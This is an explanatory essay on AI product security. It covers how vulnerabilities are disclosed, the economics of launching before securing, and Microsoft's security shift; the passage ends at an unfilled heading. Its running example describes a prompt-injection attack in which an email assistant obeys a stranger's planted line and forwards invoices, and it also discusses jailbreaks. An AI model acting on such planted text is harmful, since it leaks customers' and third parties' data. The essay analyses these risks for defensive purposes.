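# How the Security of AI Systems Changes as They Spread: Vulnerability Disclosure, Hardening and Priorities

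## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI product, and how one is reported

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with products built around machine-learning models, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that read documents or act on a person's behalf. Its practitioners look for weaknesses in these products, report them to the companies that can fix them, and try to get fixes released before attackers exploit the weaknesses. They took most of their methods from ordinary software security, where researchers and companies have spent about thirty years working out how to warn people of a weakness without helping criminals exploit it.

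Companies often sell a new technology first and secure it later. AI vendors, meaning companies that build and sell models or products with substantial AI capabilities, may be doing the same. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the subject in July 2022, and CSET's *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* includes among the problems the low priority that AI developers often give to the security of their models. Does attention to security grow as more people use AI, so that more researchers look for weaknesses and more vendors pay to repair them? And does it come before attackers have done much damage or customers have come to depend on products that nobody can easily fix? Answering either question requires knowing what counts as a weakness, and people still disagree about that for AI products.

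### One email assistant, three places of failure

A company might build an email assistant by connecting a language model to its customers' mailboxes. Customers can ask the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, find an invoice, or write and send a reply. The company writes the program that fetches and sends the mail, and rents the model from another firm. For each request, the program gives the model the customer's words and the text of the relevant messages.

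The ordinary software around the model can fail. If the programmers forgot to check who owns a mailbox, for example, one customer could open another's mail by changing a number in a web address. This flaw is not in the model, and a programmer can fix it with a few lines of code. AI products also depend on specialized libraries that have the same kinds of flaws as other software. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, published a warning about PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models. The library had flaws in how it turns stored files back into working objects, a step in which a file that has been tampered with can often introduce an attacker's code.

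An AI product can also fail in how it handles untrusted text. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger might send the customer an email that tells the assistant to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. When the customer asks for a summary, the model receives the request and the email as one stretch of text and has no dependable way to separate them. If it treats the stranger's line as an instruction from the customer, and the program lets it send mail without the customer's approval, it will forward the invoices. In February 2025, CERT/CC warned that planted text could let an attacker run code on a machine running PandasAI, a tool for questioning data in plain language. *HackedGPT*, a report by the security firm Tenable, describes a set of weaknesses in ChatGPT, including prompt injection, that could expose private information from a user's chat history.

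Finally, the model's own safeguards can fail. In a jailbreak, the customer words a request so that the assistant writes something the vendor trained it to refuse, such as a fraudulent letter from a bank. No mail has leaked, and the surrounding program has worked as intended. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked on most of the well-known chatbots.

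Whether all of these are vulnerabilities depends on the definition. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, which keeps a public list of known vulnerabilities and gives each an identifier, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The missing check and the stolen invoices easily meet this definition, but the fraudulent letter barely does. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities more loosely, as conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy." A jailbreak fits this definition if the vendor's content rules count as security policy. For such cases, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes replacing the word "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected behavior outside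 the intent and scope of a model's design. This includes bias and other faults that breach no security boundary.

Real cases mix the three. The planted line in the stranger's email did harm only because the surrounding program sent mail without asking the customer first. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, its AI working group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. If so, ordinary programmers can do much to secure AI products, even where the model's weakness remains.

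### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a weakness privately to those who can fix it, and the parties publish the details once they have a fix or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC names five roles. A finder discovers the weakness, a reporter (usually the same person) passes it on, the vendor fixes the product, and deployers, the organizations that run it, install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps the others when needed.

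The researcher reports the vulnerability by telling the vendor what they did and what happened, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. A researcher who cannot find a contact or gets no answer can go to a coordinator. With the email assistant, it is unclear whether the vendor is the company that sells the assistant or the firm that supplies the model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, point out that researchers may not know where to send a report, especially when a product's maker does not say whose model it uses. They want makers to forward such reports or name their suppliers.

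**Acknowledgment.** The vendor confirms that it has received the report and, ideally, says when it will answer. AI models don't make this step technically harder, but the vendor has to accept that the report is its responsibility. Piao and colleagues note that Boucher and Anderson got little response when they told the makers of several commercial language systems that invisible characters in a text could manipulate those systems.

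To validate a report, analysts at the vendor or the coordinator try to repeat the attack. The missing mailbox check takes minutes to confirm, since the other customer's mail either appears or does not. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email may set off the forwarding on one run and not on the next. If the trick works 2 times in 100 and each try is independent, an analyst who tries it five times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who sends it to a hundred customers has about an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

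Cattell and colleagues argue that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that a report about a model has to meet a statistical standard. For example, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a method that gets any message past the filter is very useful to report. They also warn that a researcher can collect failures that look damning but fall within the normal error rate, and that a vendor can dismiss a real problem with statistics that no outsider can check.

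Hosted models are even harder to check, because customers reach them over the internet and the firm that runs them can change them at any time. Cattell and colleagues note that users see no version number and that nobody outside the firm can reproduce the problem after a repair. If the invoice trick stops working, the researcher cannot tell whether the firm repaired the flaw, an unrelated change to the model blocked the trick, or the attempts failed by chance. The people who do this work probably also have less time to run one attack a hundred times, since participants in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) reported a sharp rise in their vulnerability workloads.

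**Severity score.** Someone then scores the weakness from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so that deployers know what to repair first. The score usually comes from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization authorized to issue CVE identifiers for certain products, and often this is the vendor itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add its own score routinely. *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in April 2026 NIST stopped doing so where a numbering authority had already given one. *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that deployers now rely mainly on the originating authority's score, except for some priority groups such as software used in federal systems. Vendors' scores for their own products therefore get fewer independent checks.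 For jailbreaks, it isn't clear what to grade. CERT/CC called its two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but said that their reach across so many services raised the risk.

**Repair.** The vendor writes and tests a fix, and the reporter confirms that it works. For the invoice trick, the company can ask its supplier to retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, or have the program ask the customer before sending anything to a new address. Only the last option resembles an ordinary patch, and it leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Repairs to models are often partial, but when the vendor hosts the service, it can change it once for all its customers, so no deployer can miss the update.

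During an embargo, everyone who knows of the weakness keeps quiet while the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week, and that someone else may find the same weakness independently. Signs that attackers are already using it are a strong reason to publish sooner. An embargo assumes that a fix is coming. If none is, the parties have to choose between warning users who can do little about it and staying silent about a lasting danger.

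Embargoes also work less well when one flaw affects several vendors, which happens easily with models. The two jailbreaks of 2025 worked on competing services with almost the same wording, so CERT/CC had to deal with many companies at once. Its published note included a statement from only one of them, which considered the matter a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The number of conversations is also a problem, since ten parties who all talk to each other directly have 45 lines of communication. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a shared system for reporting AI flaws, refers to a formal model that Householder designed in 2022 for disclosure among many parties. Reports from the shared system can reach CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how CERT/CC's experts review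 these reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they see reason to.

**Advisory and CVE identifier.** At the end of the process, the vendor, the reporter and the coordinator can each publish an advisory, a notice that explains the weakness and what to do about it. The numbering authority may have reserved a CVE identifier early on. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), it publishes the record once the identifier becomes public. Deployers can then compare the affected versions with the versions they run.

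Users of a hosted model have no version to compare and nothing to install. CVE identifiers for hosted services are rare, although Microsoft began publishing "No Action CVEs" in June 2024 and Google followed, according to the CVE Program's December board minutes (2024). These tell customers about a weakness the company has already dealt with. At the same meeting, a board member urged the program to decide when an AI flaw deserves an identifier before outside organizations did. The program's AI working group had surveyed people on that question, and the CVE Program (2025) noted "surprisingly mixed results" in January.

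Past decisions give little guidance. Cattell and colleagues could find only two CVE identifiers for machine-learning systems. One was for Proofpoint's email filter, which attackers could imitate by collecting its scores. When researchers found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw got no CVE identifier. VanHoudnos and colleagues (2020) suggested in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that giving machine-learning flaws identifiers might at least start communication between the academics who discover the flaws and the people who run the systems. Maugeri (2025) still considered it unclear in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* whether the CVE Program was ready for such flaws.

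### Are AI vulnerabilities a special kind?

The best-known case for treating machine-learning vulnerabilities separately from ordinary ones is *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), which CSET published in March 2022. It describes four ways the two tend to differ and acknowledges exceptions to each.

A model's behavior comes from its training data, so there is seldom a faulty line of code to patch, and the fixes that exist can reduce accuracy or require expensive training. The winning entry in one competition to harden image classifiers against subtle visual noise cut accuracy from 79 to 62 percent and needed training on more than a billion images. The noise still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected its GPT-3 model but did not fix it, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

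Lohn and Hoffman conclude that many machine-learning systems are inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of the weakness and cannot or will not remove it. Protecting against one attack may even help another. For example, a defense that makes it harder to hide a tank in an image may make it easier to trick the system into detecting a tank that isn't there. They compare the users of such systems to the British hospitals that were still running Windows XP when the WannaCry attack struck in 2017. These users bear the risk, so a researcher should warn them as well as the vendor.

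They describe two other differences. First, a vulnerability can be specific to one user, because systems such as face recognition on a phone adapt to their owner. An input that fools one phone may not fool another, so a security team cannot identify the vulnerable phones by their software version. Second, published attacks on machine learning tend to be less useful to criminals than attack code for ordinary software. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier fails if the classifier detects the launcher in even one video frame.

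Lohn and Hoffman wrote before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their points about patching and inherent weakness look stronger now. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's position that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly," and Google's that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features. Lohn and Hoffman's points about attacks fit chatbots much less well, because millions of people share one hosted model and a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy, which doesn't depend on physical conditions such as paint or camera angles. This also weakens their recommendation that researchers include working attacks in their disclosures more often, which they called less risky partly because such attacks seldom worked in practice.

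The opposing view is that the result matters more than the mechanism. If a stranger's text makes a system leak private data, that is a vulnerability, whether the text exploited a database (SQL injection) or a language model. Piao and colleagues, who set out both sides, trace this view to the security writers Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier. By this reasoning, AI differs mostly in how much harm people expect vendors to prevent. People don't expect the maker of a spell-checker, for example, to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive letters. Most vendors seem to agree with this view, or at least have not written separate rules for AI. Those that have are most willing to accept reports that name a broken security property. Grotto and Dempsey made a related argument in their 2021 working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. They argued that applying existing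 policies to machine learning would make organizations more aware of weaknesses they were overlooking.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Checking whether an attack breaks a security property is a good way to decide whether a report deserves attention, and by that test the stolen invoices belong in the same queue as the missing mailbox check. It does not help the analyst who has to confirm an attack that works 2 times in 100, or the engineer who has no line of code to correct. Their work depends heavily on the mechanism, and Lohn and Hoffman were right to expect trouble there. The disagreement has practical consequences for jailbreaks. A vendor that looks only for a broken security property can close the report about the fraudulent letter on the day it arrives, and the researcher who wrote it may have no one else to tell.

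## Economic models of why features come before security

A vendor that closes a jailbreak report without fixing the problem saves engineering time, but if someone later uses the jailbreak to write fraudulent letters, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product. Economists have studied similar choices in ordinary software for about twenty-five years. In most of their models, the vendor understands the risk, calculates the costs and benefits correctly, and still ships the feature before securing it.

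### Why speed pays

The best-known account is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to missing technology. He started from three properties of information technology markets. First, a product is worth more to each user when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Second, the first copy may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone drives revenue toward zero. Third, switching products is expensive, which discourages customers from leaving. Anderson cites a theoretical result that the present value of a firm's customers should equal the total cost of moving them all to a competitor.

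Markets with network effects tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is very valuable. A vendor that spends an extra year on security may lose customers to a rival. If it ships with holes instead, it can use its income to fix them. Anderson considers it rational in many of these markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3," an attitude people used to blame on Bill Gates personally.

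A platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and security makes their work harder. Windows NT came with access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which bypassed them. Stricter controls would have made Windows harder to program for and therefore less attractive. An AI vendor that wants other companies to connect their products to its assistant faces the same tradeoff each time it considers adding a permission prompt.

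The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects in the market for general-purpose AI, and warns that firms in highly competitive markets of this kind tend to underinvest in safety. It also acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. The comparison with Windows holds only partly. Training a model is expensive, but each answer also uses computing time, so an extra customer costs an AI vendor more than an extra copy of Windows cost Microsoft. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can try a rival's in a minute, while a company that has built its billing system around one vendor's agents can't switch so easily. Anderson's argument is probably strongest for customers like that company.

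### Who pays when security fails

Anderson's clearest evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. US banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concludes more generally that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails.

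He takes another example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but they are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. AI agents with access to mail and files create a similar problem. A mailbox contains other people's contracts, addresses and private messages, and an attacker who controls the assistant can use it to send those people convincing mail. They did not choose the assistant and cannot demand a safer one.

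According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Harms from agents are hard to trace partly because so many parties contribute to each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists model providers, application developers, deployers, tool providers and human supervisors, among others. It applies a rule from the economics of accident law that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Current law often departs from this rule. For example, the supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error cannot. According to the same work, no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

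*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests one way to divide it. The agent's provider would answer for privacy breaches the agent causes and for actions outside the scope the user authorized. The platform on which the agent acts would answer for negligent authentication or interface security. The account holder would answer for malicious instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under this scheme, the stolen invoices would probably be the provider's responsibility, since the customer had only asked for a summary. The proposal is a judgment about who can best control each risk, and the paper's model doesn't single out one liability rule.

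Insurance could also put a price on risk for vendors and deployers, but insurers would first have to work out what to charge. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that the losses a model causes depend on the customer, the task and the assets it can reach, so it proposes pricing each monitored episode of work instead of each product. Experts checked 300 of the paper's records and accepted the economic labels on 295. That is encouraging for the labeling, but some of the records were synthetic, and an insurer would still need customers willing to log everything their agents do.

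### Buyers who can't judge security

Customers often don't punish insecure vendors by buying elsewhere, and Anderson explains why with George Akerlof's "market for lemons." Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with even odds of getting a good car will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are left for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

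Buyers can't easily judge security software or the security of other products, just as Akerlof's used-car buyers can't judge the quality of a car. They can see that one email assistant drafts better replies than another, but not that it resists planted instructions better, so they won't pay extra for that resistance. AI vendors may be in a worse position than Akerlof's dealers, who know which of their cars are bad, because vendors often don't know how many jailbreaks still work on their own models. If buyers won't pay extra for security, vendors have little commercial reason to find out.

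Recent work extends the argument to AI agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a lemons market for agents' work, in which cheap, unaudited agents crowd out carefully checked ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) built such a market for a user study, mixing high- and low-quality AI systems and varying how much participants could learn about each. It argues that even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption if it reliably marked the inaccurate systems. Participants could also learn from experience over repeated trials. Experience helps customers judge accuracy, but it is a poorer guide to security because they can use an insecure assistant for years without noticing a problem.

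Certificates are the obvious remedy, but their record is mixed. Anderson compares the US government's Orange Book, under which the government evaluated products it would itself rely on, with the later Common Criteria, under which vendors paid for their own evaluations. Vendors could then shop around for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in none of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which considers certificates for agents, cites Edelman's 2009 finding that websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

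*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) raises a different objection, aimed at the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Act, a product's CE mark is supposed to show buyers that it meets security requirements. But attackers now have increasingly capable AI agents, and the Act has no mechanism to account for this, so a product can keep its mark while its real security declines. The paper concludes that such a mark is worse than none. This seems right for buyers who would otherwise have taken precautions, but too strong for those who would have bought the product anyway.

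### Releasing early and repairing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised version published in 2006) models how a software firm decides when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. In the model, an earlier release leaves more bugs in the product. The central assumption is that a patch, like the software itself, costs something to create but almost nothing to copy.

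Market size matters because the cost of writing a patch is spread across all users. If a patch costs $500,000 to write (an invented figure), it costs 50 cents per user with a million users and a cent per user with 50 million. A carmaker, by contrast, has to pay to fix every car it recalls. So a software vendor has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later, when more people use it. Arora and colleagues also find that patching ability and early entry reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in its capacity to patch can enter the market sooner.

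According to *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Presumably customers gain from having the product sooner, and the monopolist ignores the part of that gain it can't charge for. In the 2003 version, which adds a competitor, the firm with the more valuable product always enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and invests more in patching. An early release with bugs can therefore be good for everyone, at least when the bugs are ordinary faults. Security holes are different because attackers look for them, and the loss may fall on people who never bought the product.

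Who bears that loss matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. A vendor can launch an AI assistant now or harden it first.

- If it launches now, it earns 10 million dollars from early customers, spends 4 million on later repairs, and causes 20 million in expected breach losses.
- If it waits, it spends 2 million, earns nothing extra and, to keep things simple, causes no breach losses.

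Let *s* be the share of the breach losses that the vendor itself pays, through compensation, fines or lost business. Launching then earns the vendor 10 − 4 − 20*s*, or 6 − 20*s*, million, and waiting earns it −2 million. Waiting is better for the vendor only when 6 − 20*s* is less than −2, or when *s* exceeds 0.4. At a share of 0.25, the vendor launches and makes 1 million, while other people lose 15 million. If the 10 million also fairly measures the value of early use, launching leaves everyone together 14 million worse off, compared with 2 million for waiting.

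More generally, the vendor waits when *s* is greater than (early earnings + cost of waiting − later repairs) ÷ breach losses. Small changes to the invented numbers change this threshold a lot.

| Change to the example | Vendor waits only if its share exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Later repairs cost 1 million instead of 4 million | 0.55 |
| Waiting also loses 5 million in customers to a rival | 0.65 |
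| Launching also costs the vendor 5 million in reputation | 0.15 |

The second row shows that cheap repairs, though usually a good thing, also give vendors a reason to launch with more holes. The third row is Anderson's race for the market, in which a vendor that would prefer to wait may still launch if it expects its competitors to.

Competition can also affect how vendors handle flaws after release. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared. It found that competition from direct rivals, and from vendors in other markets whose products had the same flaw, influenced how long a vendor took to issue a patch. This could matter for AI, where one jailbreak often works on many companies' models.

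### When attackers take an interest

Breach losses are fixed in the example, but in practice they depend on whether anyone attacks. In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to ask when criminals, who then focused almost entirely on Windows, would start writing malicious software for Apple's Mac.

Suppose the rival platform has a share *f* of all computers and no defenses, and the dominant platform has the rest. Defenses stop a fraction *p* of attacks on the dominant platform. If every computer is worth the same to a criminal, the return from an attack is proportional to *f* on the rival and to (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) on the dominant platform. Attackers turn to the rival when *f*/(1 − *f*) exceeds 1 − *p*. O'Donnell assumed that antivirus programs stopped 80 percent of attacks on Windows, so the threshold is about 17 percent of the market.

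Criminals attacked Macs sooner than that. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) puts the Mac's share at about 11 percent in April 2012, when the Flashback trojan infected some 700,000 Macs. An article that month on MacSurfer, a news site for Apple users, attributed this to improved antivirus programs. In one test, even the worst of them detected 93 percent of malicious programs, which lowers the threshold to about 6.5 percent. Better defenses on the leading product therefore make its smaller competitors more attractive to attackers.

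The explanation is plausible, but figures for the detection rate and the Mac's share vary so much that the model can be fitted to almost any date. The best program in the same test detected 99.7 percent, which would put the threshold at about 0.3 percent and make the attacks many years late. For the Mac's share, TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) quotes one estimate of 9.7 percent of computer sales and another of between 11.7 and 17.6 percent of web visitors in several countries. Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, gives just over 5 percent of the worldwide market in 2011, when mass-market fake antivirus programs for the Mac appeared.

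O'Donnell admitted to simplifying. He left out the time criminals need to learn a new system, and he ignored targeted attacks, in which one computer can be worth far more than another. A reader of *perception versus action, when should Apple act?* (2010), a post on the security blog Financial Cryptography, objected that criminals care about how many machines they can reach, regardless of market share. On this view, a product in a growing market becomes a target even if its share never changes.

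The model is still useful for the direction it predicts, and it helps explain why a lack of attacks is poor evidence of security. Securelist notes that a 2007 project called the Month of Apple Bugs had already shown that the Mac's software was full of exploitable flaws. These flaws existed for years before criminals widely exploited them. Similarly, an AI product that nobody has attacked yet may just be too small to be worth attacking.

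Two of O'Donnell's assumptions fit AI products badly, so attacks will probably come earlier than his model predicts. He assumed that criminals must choose one platform, but attackers can try one jailbreak on many chatbots, as with the two CERT/CC reported, so a small vendor can't count on attackers choosing a larger one. He also assumed that all targets are worth the same. A small vendor's agent may have access to its users' mail and files. If that made each user worth five times as much to a criminal as each user of the leading chatbot, and *p* stayed at 0.8, the threshold would fall from about 17 percent to about 4 percent.

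### What changes when the product is a hosted model

The vendor of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once, which makes later repairs cheaper and strengthens the case for launching early, as in the second row of the table. But because the vendor also runs the service, it bears more of the cost of defects, which ought to make it more careful.

*Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 model of ordinary hosted software, finds that a vendor hosting its own software bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. Yet the hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them, and it makes a larger profit. A vendor that bears more of the losses therefore doesn't always take more care, although the simple launch-or-wait example might suggest that it would. The model doesn't cover AI, and one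 of its premises may hold less well there. Central hosting makes a repair cheap to deliver, but someone still has to find one that works, and for a jailbreak the vendor may have only a filter that blocks the known wording.

Agents can also increase the expected losses from a breach without changing the vendor's decision to launch. Suppose the assistant in the example gains access to customers' mail, and expected breach losses double from 20 million to 40 million. If all of the extra loss falls on outsiders, the vendor still pays 6 million, which is now 15 percent of the total instead of 30 percent, and it launches as before. If the law made it pay 30 percent of the larger total, it would owe 12 million and would wait.

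*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model of such incentives. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms *a* + *b*/*n*^β per unit sold, where *n* is the amount of safety data used to train the model, so each addition of data reduces the cost by less than the one before. Tsoy considers minor errors, such as unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. But the formula is identical to one that the economists Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches, so the results may carry over to security to some extent.

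In this model, the provider may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but it can collect only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would sometimes be better off paying the provider to do more, but none does because each negotiates separately. The firms themselves generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, since a safer product helps each firm compete with the others. Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and adds only what the provider hasn't supplied, so while the firms are still investing, extra effort by the provider doesn't change the total level of safety. Stronger competition doesn't always improve safety, because it reduces the profits that firms use to pay for it.

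Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises investment if it has any effect, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents has much less effect, since the provider can pass the cost on in its fees. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* seems to disagree about liability, finding that people who deploy agents check them too little whenever they bear only part of the harm, and that strict liability makes them check more.

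Both can be right, because they assume the harm falls on different people. In Tsoy's model, the losses already fall on firms that pay the provider and can bargain with it over them, so liability mostly moves money between companies that have a contract. People whose messages are in someone else's mailbox have no contract with any company in the supply chain, so liability would make companies pay for harm that none of them paid for before. If so, the case for making providers liable is weakest for a chatbot that embarrasses the company using it and strongest for agents that can injure strangers.

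A few large vendors supply much of the market, and they have reputations to lose. In the example, a reputational cost of 5 million lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.15, the same amount by which losing customers worth 5 million to a rival raises it. But a breach damages a vendor's reputation only if people learn of it and connect it with the vendor. This is likely when a famous chatbot leaks its users' conversations, but much less likely when a small company's assistant forwards some invoices and nobody outside the company knows whose model it uses.

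### Launch first, or secure by design

Some security writers think vendors are right to launch first. Financial Cryptography argues that there is an economic rationale for delaying security until a real attacker appears. Microsoft largely ignored security in the 1990s and made its shareholders a great deal of money before it changed course in 2002. Protection costs money and annoys users, and a vendor that builds it too early may guard against attacks that never come. AI researchers, for example, spent years before 2022 studying visual noise that fools image classifiers. Defenses against those attacks would not have protected a company's first chatbot from malicious instructions in an email.

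Early users also help to find faults. August and Niculescu (2013) describe how automatic error reports make bugs cheaper to detect and repair once a product is on the market. They quote Microsoft's statement that such reports helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update. The drawback is lower quality at first. Error reports work better for crashes than for security holes, because a crash triggers a report, while an attacker who finds a hole has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

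The opposing position, usually called secure by design, is that vendors should build protections in from the start, since some early choices become too costly to reverse. Much of the argument comes from Anderson, who imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes on average a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find many thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it after a year at 10 percent, but his own stated rates imply only 1 percent. Finding and patching bugs one at a time therefore leaves the attacker with the advantage in any large product.

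He sees two better options. A single change can remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common kind of memory error. A vendor can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. The second option depends heavily on timing, because a small, strict core makes programs harder to write. Once thousands of developers have written programs that assume wide privileges, the vendor can't remove those privileges without breaking the programs.

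The email assistant has the same problem. If the company requires the customer's approval for mail to new addresses from the first day, developers will build their products around that step, but if it adds the requirement in the third year, every automated process that emails a new address overnight will stop until the customer is awake to approve it. Adding the missing mailbox check, by contrast, takes a few lines of code in either year and only stops people from reading other customers' mail.

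This suggests that both sides are right, but about different flaws. Vendors can often wait for real use to reveal ordinary coding errors and particular jailbreak wordings, provided that the losses in the meantime are small or fall on the vendor. They should decide what an agent may do without asking before launch, because customers will build on those decisions. They don't need to see real attacks first, since the danger of letting a program act on a stranger's text is clear before the first sale.

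A vendor could also release the assistant to a few thousand customers with automatic sending switched off and learn about the threats while the design is still cheap to change, but it would give up some early income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A competitor that launches with sending switched on may well have the larger share of the market by the time the careful vendor is ready.

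## What happened to earlier software as it spread

In the 1990s Microsoft was less cautious than its competition, and it made security a priority only after worms had spread through its products. People often cite this history as evidence that security improves after software is widely adopted. Researchers who later counted vulnerabilities in Windows and other software found a less consistent pattern, and some products reached millions of buyers without becoming secure.

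### Microsoft changes course

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red copied itself between machines running IIS, Microsoft's web server. It exploited a buffer overflow, an error that lets an attacker replace some of a program's instructions by sending more data than the program has reserved memory for. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reports that Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers, and lists other worms and viruses that troubled Windows users at the time, including Nimda and "I Love You." Many of the victims were Microsoft's customers, so the company had a commercial reason to respond.

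On January 15, 2002, Microsoft chairman Bill Gates emailed all the company's employees. He wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features, but that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security" (eWeek, *Gates*). Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) credits the plan to Craig Mundie, an executive who wanted the company to focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

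Outsiders had reasons for doubt. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it better odds because it came from top management. Gates cited a change to the Outlook mail program that blocked email viruses as an example of good work. The Register, a technology news site, replied that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make that simple change.

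Microsoft stopped work on Windows. The USENIX slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers would halt development for February 2002 to take security training. The halt ended up lasting about two months, and the Windows teams also used it to review old code. Microsoft later turned this work into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security steps for its product teams. Teams outside Windows complained that the steps suited only Windows, so Microsoft had to adapt them.

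The review missed some vulnerabilities, including the one that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. That vulnerability was present even in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows that Microsoft released after the halt.

Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack warned in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) that progress toward trustworthiness is harder to judge than progress on speed or features. Windows Vista, which Microsoft built under the SDL, illustrates the difficulty. Microsoft pointed out that researchers disclosed 66 vulnerabilities in Vista during its first year, about 45 percent fewer than the 119 they disclosed in the older Windows XP over the same period. Clark, Frei and colleagues objected in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) that XP had by then been on sale for six years. In its own first year, XP had only 28.

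Neither comparison is fair. In 2007, XP ran on far more machines than Vista, so more people were probably searching it for vulnerabilities. In XP's first year, fewer people were probably searching any product than in 2007. Vista also contained a lot of old code, and Clark and colleagues found that 61 percent of its vulnerabilities had come from earlier versions of Windows. The SDL could have removed those only if someone had rewritten or rechecked the old code. The SDL may well have made Windows safer, but we can't tell from these counts by how much.

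### The quiet period after release

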